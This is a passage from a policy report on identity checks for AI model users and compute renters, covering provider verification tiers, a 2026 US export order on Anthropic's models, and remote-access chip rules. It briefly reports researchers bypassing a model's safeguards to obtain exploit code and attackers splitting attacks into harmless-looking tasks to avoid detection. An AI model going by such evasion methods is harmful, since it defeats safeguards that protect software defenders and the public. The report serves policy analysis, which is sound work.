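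OpenAI adds a step after approval. The looser safeguards apply only if the organisation has enabled Daybreak and the user, or the software, has turned it on for the request. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply, including to a vetted company's routine work.

A company can respond to a problem with a user by refusing a single request, limiting the user's access, or banning the account. When a request to Fable 5 is refused, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI limits applicants who fail verification to the access they already had. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed repeated policy violations, an unsupported location and being under 18 among the reasons for a ban after verification.

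Checks can fail for innocent reasons, such as a blurred photograph or an expired licence, so milder responses are appropriate. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers help from staff. OpenAI says that nobody can override a result manually and that it gives no further details of a decision, although some customers can retry or appeal. A wrong rejection harms a customer much less when the check controls access to one capability rather than the whole account.

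### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic distinguish between customers in a way its checks could not. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

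Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export", so the letter covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco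 as well as a customer in Toronto.

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which had not been used for this purpose before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explained that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. One reported motive was that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed because it rests on anonymous sources.

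The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day, including the US citizens the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that foreign specialists who had been using the models to defend computer systems also lost access.

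Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have sorted customers by nationality, because they covered only some users and accepted driver's licences, which foreign residents can hold. A passport would have been better evidence but not always sufficient, because US export rules generally do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Business customers were a larger problem, because an employer's account may serve thousands of people whose citizenship only the employer knows.

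Some requests come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to the models, because a foreign employee might be using the models through them. Anthropic would see only the customer's API key on such a request.

Commerce first relaxed the restriction without requiring checks on users' nationality. Its second letter, on 26 June, listed approved organisations in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the listed entities "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. All other organisations remained barred. Anthropic could comply because it only had to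 recognise an organisation's account, while the organisation managed who used it.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, written for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described those on it as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Foreign partners had to wait.

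The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some websites claim that it came back on 18 June with nationality checks, but Bove's account in Fortune and Deutsche Welle's contradict them.

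The promises did not include a nationality check. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also argued that the order addressed a small problem, because several less capable models could find the same weaknesses and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, the order kept foreigners away from an ability they could get elsewhere. Even a perfect nationality check would also have let American criminals through.

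The case shows that an order with immediate effect forces a company that does not check nationality to choose between breaking the law and cutting off everyone. It does not prove that a company could never check nationality. A government that wanted such checks would have to give companies time to build them, state which documents are enough, and decide whether employers may vouch for their staff.

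### What a name adds to monitoring, and what it cannot show

A company that monitors use of its model can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, as happened with GTG-1002. Verifying customers' names makes bans harder to evade. A customer whose email address is banned can open another account with a new address, but if the company bans a verified person and allows each person only one account, that person needs someone else's documents or access from a reseller.

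A verified name can also help investigators find a culprit, though they sometimes manage without one. Avis (2026), in the newsletter *Papers at the Front Door*, describes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on hacks of South Korean banks. The attacker had left his folders open on the internet, including his chats with AI systems and a request for a CV listing the campaign's results. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that he might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong. A more careful attacker would leave less to find, and a verified account might then be the only lead.

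A verified name also makes legal penalties more credible. Applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme must describe their work and accept its terms, and a company that wants to serve outside customers must name an officer who signs off. An identified person who lies risks a lawsuit or prosecution. This should deter a dishonest employee or a criminal within reach of the courts, but it would do little against a state hacking group whose government protects it.

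Verifying a user's identity does not reveal their intent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, illustrated this in November 2026 with two people who give a model the same prompt, asking it to map the services that a network exposes to the internet. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware crew. Verification can establish that the first works for a testing firm and has the hospital's permission, but not that they will stay within that permission. Anthropic therefore bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

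### The Cato Institute's objection

The Cato Institute used the example in a broader case against know-your-customer duties for AI companies. It imagined a law requiring model companies to monitor every customer doing "cyber-related" work. Penetration testing, research into weaknesses and routine software repairs could all qualify, with no clear line between risky and ordinary work. A company facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every doubtful case, and officials would receive more reports than they could read.

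The main evidence comes from banking. According to the Cato Institute, US bank-reporting law cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the IRS, or roughly 100,000 reports for each investigation. This ratio probably understates the system's usefulness, because it leaves out other agencies that use the reports. It still shows how easily a broad duty to report can generate paperwork.

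The think tank expects honest firms to answer questions truthfully and criminals to lie, so the checks would sort customers by honesty. It also worries that a thief could use the records, which would describe the security work of thousands of firms, to learn which companies had which unrepaired weaknesses. Researchers who knew that a company was keeping their questions might stop asking them or move to open-weight models, and small firms would bear more of the cost than large ones. The think tank wants governments to try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practice first. It accepts checks only when a developer gives a small group early access to its most capable systems.

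That exception can extend beyond early access. A company can restrict a few specific abilities, such as writing working exploits, and check only the people who ask for them, without having to sort its customers into risky and ordinary users. Anthropic tells customers that they do not need verification to review code or repair known faults. If the safeguards block their work, they can apply, and the review concerns what they want to do.

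The classifiers still have to draw an unclear line between risky and ordinary work, and Anthropic admits that they block harmless requests. But a mistake does less harm, because a harmless request that they flag leads to a refusal or an answer from a weaker model rather than a report to the government, and the customer can apply for access. The evidence is also harder to fake than a declaration, because an outside body has issued much of it.

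The company can further reduce the number of people it must check by giving them finished results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model towards harm. Security products from Anthropic's partners can run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a proposed repair or an alert, so someone at the rural hospital could benefit without being able to ask for an exploit. Anthropic would then vet the product's maker and how the product works.

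The Cato Institute's concern about records still applies. A programme for security professionals has fewer members than a general one, but its logs would be especially useful to an attacker. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would spread the records out. This option was not yet generally available in early December 2026. Small firms still face more work than large ones that already hold accreditations. Anthropic also reported that Red Team reviews were taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

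Narrow checks also work only if a dangerous request looks dangerous. Anthropic's programme covers its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so it includes models that attackers have used. But a customer who splits an attack into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did, may never trigger an identity check. To find that customer, the company has to monitor how the requests relate to each other.

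## Checking the companies that rent large amounts of computing power

A compute provider can investigate a large customer more thoroughly than a model company can investigate most of its users, because the contract is worth millions of dollars. The provider must decide which rentals are large enough to justify an investigation and what to do with the information it collects. Egan and Heim proposed answers to both questions in 2023, when US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their AI chips.

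### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim started with a threshold measured in total FLOP. A provider would check any customer whose project would use at least as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold at the time. The provider would often learn the total from the contract. If a customer bought extra computing power over time, the provider would keep a running total and start the check before the customer reached the threshold.

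They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It might need to be lowered because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, or raised if society becomes better at coping with that capability. Efficiency has since improved so much that a threshold left at the GPT-4 level, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have missed Kimi K2.5.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect the company papers and owners' details described earlier and compare them with government registers. It would then look for signs that the customer fits a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim suggested these:

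- The customer is on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods.
- Its owners, directors or senior managers have ties to a country of concern.
- Its internet addresses are in such a country, or large amounts of data flow to and from there.
- The source of its money is unclear.
- It requests much more computing power than developers typically use for leading models.

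A request for an unusual amount of computing power, which has nothing to do with nationality, is the only sign on the list that would probably draw attention to a well-financed American company attempting a much larger training run than anyone before it.

A match would lead to a report to the government but not necessarily to a refusal. Egan and Heim suggested that companies on the Entity List should need a licence to rent above the threshold. For other customers, officials would use the reports to learn who was renting how much computing power, and could add restrictions once they understood the risk.

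Egan and Heim argued against simply banning Chinese customers, as a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have done. They expected that a ban would be hard to enforce and that US cloud companies and chipmakers would lose market share as Chinese firms built their own capacity or rented elsewhere. It is hard to say whether they were right, because for the next three years the United States neither enforced such a ban nor collected the reports they wanted instead.

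In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* gave compute providers a wider set of duties, which covered the running of finished models as well as their development. Heim and colleagues described four roles for a provider:

- As a securer, it protects customers' models and its own data centres from theft and sabotage.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and their computing use that policymakers may need.
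- As a verifier, it checks whether customers' activities match what they have declared or what the rules allow.
- As an enforcer, it limits or ends the access of a customer who breaks the rules.

Security protects against the theft of model weights, which no identity check can prevent. Verification is the most difficult role, because a provider normally can't see inside a customer's workload. Enforcement is technically simple but commercially awkward, because a provider that acts on a false alarm could interrupt weeks of training by one of its largest customers. A provider would probably want clear instructions from a regulator before stopping a customer's work.

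### How US rules moved from chips to rentals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips shipped to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau (National Law Review, 2026). BIS did not say whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company had bought them "for" that company. Its general guidance on cloud computing suggested that it had not. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that computing power is a service outside export rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

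In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule closer to what Egan and Heim had in mind. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was based on executive orders from 2021 and 2023. BIS had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

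The 2024 rule, which would have made reporting compulsory, seems to have gone no further. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reports that the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and the congressmen would have had less reason to propose this if reporting were already compulsory.

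The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes this decision as allowing Chinese firms to rent Nvidia chips abroad. It cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that such remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power.

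On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled chips, issue licences for it and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Three days later BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed how officials review applications for licences to sell certain chips to China. A Chinese company that buys chips under such a licence has less need to rent them.

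The Remote Access Security Act had sponsors from both parties in the Senate, but it had not become law by 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a new push to put stricter chip controls into the year-end defence bill. The push followed allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had helped provide restricted chips to China. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

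### What the November 2026 rule requires

The government put its rule on remote access into effect on 19 November 2026 without waiting for the bill. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule controls rentals by restricting the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP "to or for" restricted companies. These are companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The word "for" extends the rule to some customers who train or supply models for restricted companies. In US export law,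 "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS reviews each application case by case.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. The data centre plans to rent 500 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, 400 to a Chinese AI start-up and the rest to Japanese companies. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the subsidiary would have access to about 7.9 million TPP and the start-up to about 6.3 million. Each is below the threshold, but together they total 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether to add separate restricted customers together. A cautious seller would add them and apply for a licence.

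The data centre could not avoid the problem by serving the two customers from two linked sites, because the threshold applies across all linked sites together. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital.

Before shipping the servers, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included this so that companies could not use restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the controls. If the carmaker moved its computing subsidiary to Singapore and sold it to a friendly investor, the subsidiary might no longer have a Chinese parent, but a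 check on control could still reveal the connection. Unlike the banks' 25% rule, the quoted wording gives no minimum stake, so it is unclear how small a Chinese shareholding a data centre must look for.

If the Japanese data centre refused to discuss its customers, or did not know who owned them, BIS would presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolved the doubt before going ahead. US banks can usually accept what a customer's representative tells them about ownership, but a chip seller that goes ahead without an answer risks breaking the law, so it gains nothing by not asking. Making the seller responsible is probably the most useful feature of the rule, because BIS can examine an American seller's files much more easily than those of a data centre abroad.

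The duties continue after delivery. The seller must tell the data centre that a later change to a restricted use needs permission, and must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre started with only Japanese customers and later rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips had not moved. The operator would need a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June.

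Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day transition period, if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that applying by that date is not enough and that the rule does not define "significant volume". If BIS does not decide applications in time, operators will have to choose between dropping these customers and risking penalties, which Mint lists as fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist.

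One of the rule's two important gaps is deliberate. A data centre needs no licence when restricted companies use its computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS considers such systems a smaller threat to national security. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

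The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. According to National Law Review, it does not cover computing rented in American data centres, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, although sanctions and other US laws might still block the deal. Egan and Heim proposed starting with American cloud companies instead. US officials can investigate a provider in Virginia directly, but with the 2024 identification rule apparently abandoned, that provider seems to have no general duty to identify its customers or report a large training run.

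A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Companies with a parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS. An American cloud company could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies there.

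### What 12 million TPP catches

The number of chips that reaches the threshold depends on the model. National Law Review calculated the following:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The earlier figure of 750 H100s comes from rounding the chip's TPP to 16,000. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

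To see what a customer could train with this many chips, assume that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and that a training run achieves 35% of that, close to the figure in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The 758 chips would then perform:

758 × 0.35 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would need about 37,000 of the same chips to finish in 90 days. That is almost 50 times the number the export rule allows without a licence. A restricted company that rented just under the limit would take about 12 years to finish the run. The rule would therefore catch any attempt to train a model of that size on rented chips at a single data centre or a linked group, if the seller or operator learned who the customer was.

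Smaller models need fewer chips, closer to the limit. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about 2,100 H100s for 90 days, nearly three times the limit, so a company that wanted to finish that quickly would have to apply for a licence. It could instead stay below the limit, but training would then take about nine months, as calculated earlier, plus time for experiments before the final run.

The rule does not account for how long a customer rents chips, because TPP measures capacity rather than work done. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold but performs only about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A customer who rents 700 for a year stays below it and performs about 7.7 × 10²⁴, over 60 times as much. A threshold in total FLOP, as Egan and Heim proposed, would rank these customers correctly. But a customer can buy more computing after signing the contract, so the provider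 has to keep a running total, whereas a chip seller can count capacity before shipping. BIS could combine the two measures by also requiring data centres to report customers whose total use over a year passes a set amount.

The threshold is much too high to catch most uses of a finished model. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard eight-chip servers could hold the weights and leave about 280 gigabytes for the data that the model works on. These 16 chips have a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost $40 an hour.

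A restricted company could run 47 such copies and remain below 12 million TPP. A hacking group would need far fewer, and would escape the rule even if a data centre knew who it was. Lowering the threshold to 250,000 TPP would cover the group, but data centres would then have to investigate the ownership of university laboratories and small start-ups that rent two servers. Someone could still run a smaller model on a few chips.

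BIS states that the rule is meant to limit running advanced models as well as training them. The rule can do this for large operations, such as a chatbot with millions of users or a government programme that runs thousands of AI agents at once. It might also make such services more expensive for Chinese companies, which would have to use domestic chips or obtain a licence. The size of a rental is almost useless for identifying an individual attacker.

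### Privacy, foreign governments and the law

The rule requires data centres to collect information even about customers who have no connection with a restricted country. A Japanese bank that rents 100 chips may have to reveal its owners so that the data centre can show it has checked them. The data centre must then give the chip seller some account of its checks. The seller may do business with the bank's competitors and may have to pass the information to BIS.

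Egan and Heim compared the privacy problem with the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016, and warned that rules giving access to customers' data would provoke the industry. Their scheme would measure a project from what the customer's order already shows, such as the type of cluster and the hours of use. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

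This addresses the concern about trade secrets better than the concern about ownership records. The rule requires "sufficient information" about the data centre's checks, which could mean a description of its procedures and their results rather than a copy of every customer's file. BIS could protect customers by confirming that such a description is enough. Until it does, a seller that fears a penalty will probably request more than it needs.

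Banks have started to make similar requests. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes banks including Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's DBS demanding that clients connected with data centres disclose who uses their chips. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips intended for the Chinese company ByteDance. Banks can make the rule more effective because data centres need loans to expand, but their involvement also means that more companies hold sensitive information about data centres' customers.

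Foreign governments complain instead that a data centre in Malaysia needs the US government's permission to serve a Chinese customer, even though doing so may break no Malaysian law. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that Singapore was studying a crackdown that could end the region's data-centre boom. According to The Insider, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce US export controls but does not want companies to use the country to evade them.

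The United States answers that the chips depend on its technology, so it may set conditions on their sale. This argument is reasonable for new chips, since a buyer can refuse the conditions and buy something else. It is weaker for operators who bought their chips before November 2026 and signed long contracts with Chinese customers when BIS appeared to allow such contracts.

It also leaves the problem of checking paperwork in other countries. Mint reports that the US government is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, but the cooperation of local authorities would help them considerably. Egan and Heim recommended building international support from the start, and the banks' system has such support. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets standards for customer checks that its members put into their own laws. This system also involves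 pressure, since the task force lists countries that fail to meet the standards and calls for countermeasures. But its members have agreed on the standards and can enforce them at home without appearing to work for a foreign government.

BIS may also lack the legal authority for part of the rule. WilmerHale notes that the Export Control Reform Act covers exports of goods, software and technology, while the November rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the bureau's powers. That suggests BIS did not already have those powers.

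Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) call the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Sellers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips for restricted companies, and the rule applies the same principle to chips that those companies use remotely. This defence works best for new sales, because BIS has long required licences for goods based on their intended use, and a seller who knows that a data centre will serve a restricted customer knows the intended use. It works less well for an operator that already has the chips and signs a new customer, because BIS has to call that a transfer even though the same company keeps the same chips in the same building. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

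The rule's authorship has added to the doubts about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff will have less to go on when they interpret terms such as "significant volume" if other officials chose the wording, although who drafted the rule does not decide whether it is lawful.

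BIS also now maintains that its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" in China always applied when a restricted company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call such claims "contestable", with good reason, because companies had relied on BIS's earlier guidance that computing services were not exports. A company that discloses old contracts may be admitting to an offence that a court would not recognise, while one that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS is right. Congress could give BIS clear authority over future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but that would not settle the dispute over contracts signed since 2023.

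## How many providers must comply and how many customers they must check

The November 2026 rule applies to data centres worldwide because a restricted company refused in one country could otherwise rent the same chips in another. Identity checks on users of models have the same problem. The number of companies that must take part depends on how many can supply what the customer wants, and on what the check is for.

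If a government wants to reduce the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers, each provider that turns them away helps in proportion to the chips it owns, so the government can get most of what it wants from the few largest owners. If it instead wants to stop one hacking group from running an open-weight model on two rented servers, providers with 99% of all chips could refuse the group and it would still find two servers among the remaining 1%. Market share is a poor measure of how well checks would stop such a group, because it reflects where ordinary customers go, while an evader looks for a provider that does not check.

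### Companies with the strongest hosted models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. As long as no one else offers equally capable models, a government that wants to control access to the newest capabilities has to deal with only about five companies and the resellers of their models.

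Payment records measure AI suppliers' business customers better than surveys do. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards, has records of which AI suppliers more than 50,000 American businesses pay. VentureBeat (2026) reports that 34.4% of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, while 50.6% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 66.7%, which exceeds 50.6% by about 16 points, so at least 16% of the businesses must have paid both companies. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, had put the overlap at 16% in February, twice its level a year earlier. If it was still about 16% in April, almost every business that paid for AI paid at least one of these two.

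The Decoder (2026) notes that Ramp's data measure how many firms pay a supplier, not how much they use it, and that most of the firms are American. The data also exclude private users. Google's Gemini app has a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), about as many as Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's products. The headline figure in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* excludes Google because Google is not a start-up.

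The developers also sell through the large cloud companies. Microsoft's platform had more than 80,000 customers and over 11,000 models in late 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Global cloud infrastructure spend up 25% in Q3*. Customers can also use gateways such as OpenRouter, which gives them one account for querying models from many companies. The gateway is then the business best placed to ask who the customer is.

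More than five companies therefore have to check identities, but the five developers can decide who the others are. A developer can make checks a condition of resale and cut off any cloud company or gateway that doesn't do them.

### Companies that host open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures AI providers and routes requests to them. In the last three months of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 providers, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. The researchers describe their data as a sample, so the true number is probably higher.

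If 23 of those 24 hosts checked every customer, the compliance rate would be 96%, but a user who did not want to be checked could still go to the 24th, or rent chips and run the model without a host.

A user who switched to a provider without identity checks would not necessarily get worse service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found between four and eleven hosts for each. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (the median was 0.05). A customer could typically pay half what the most expensive host charged by choosing the cheapest reliable host that was about as accurate as the best. Some hosts performed badly, so a user evading checks might have to try several. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, for example, ranged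 from 40% to 75% depending on the host.

Hosts also enter and leave the market. He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days and again after 43. The best host had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by the first repeat and in 2 of 18 between the first and second repeats, sometimes because a host had left the market. A government that kept a list of approved hosts would have to revise it often.

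Concentrating on the most popular model would not shorten the list much either. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight use on the gateway in late 2024, but a year later no model accounted for more than a quarter.

### Companies that own the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power as the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's share at about 25%, or around 5 million H100s, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

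The number of small providers grew even as ownership became more concentrated. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips, up from 124 in October 2024, though some of the increase may come from better tracking. The commercial directory viabandwidth (2026) listed 588 in July 2026, with capacity in 48 countries, but had verified only 157 as direct operators. Its total is weaker evidence because the directory offers sponsorship and benefits from making the market look large. Any count depends on whether it includes resellers and firms with a few servers.

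Revenue is a poorer guide than chip ownership. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon has 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These figures cover all cloud services, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The estimates also include companies that sell access to models, so Anthropic has a 2% share even though it rents nearly all its chips.

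Owners outside the five largest hold 29% of computing power, equal to about 5.8 million H100s. Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 37,000 H100s. In principle these owners could supply about 150 such runs at once, but few of them have enough chips in one place for a single run. CoreWeave, the largest specialised provider, is an exception. Epoch AI credits it with 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which would be about 780,000 H100s at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power.

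For a run of this size, then, a government needs the few providers with very large clusters to comply. A customer who wants 758 H100s, the threshold in the November rule, can choose from many more providers, and one who wants two servers can choose from practically all of them.

Checks on rentals would not cover companies that use their own chips. According to Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, or roughly 30% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power, accounted for 2.9 million. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own, accounted for the other 3.2 million. A government that checked only rentals would therefore miss more than half of the five developers' computing power. To know about every very large training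 run, it would also need records from those three companies, similar to the in-house records that Egan and Heim suggested.

The share of the world's computing power outside the United States is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI does not track where the chips it counts are located and American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. About 15% of Nvidia's AI revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects backed by governments outside the United States, which gives a partial indication. Most of the owners appear to be companies rather than states.

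### How carefully many small firms check

Strong evidence on this question comes from firms that set up companies for clients. According to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a shell company has no employees or business of its own, but it can hold bank accounts and own property. An anonymous owner can use it to move bribes or launder money. International standards therefore require firms that sell shell companies to collect identity documents from customers.

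For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for anonymous companies. Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

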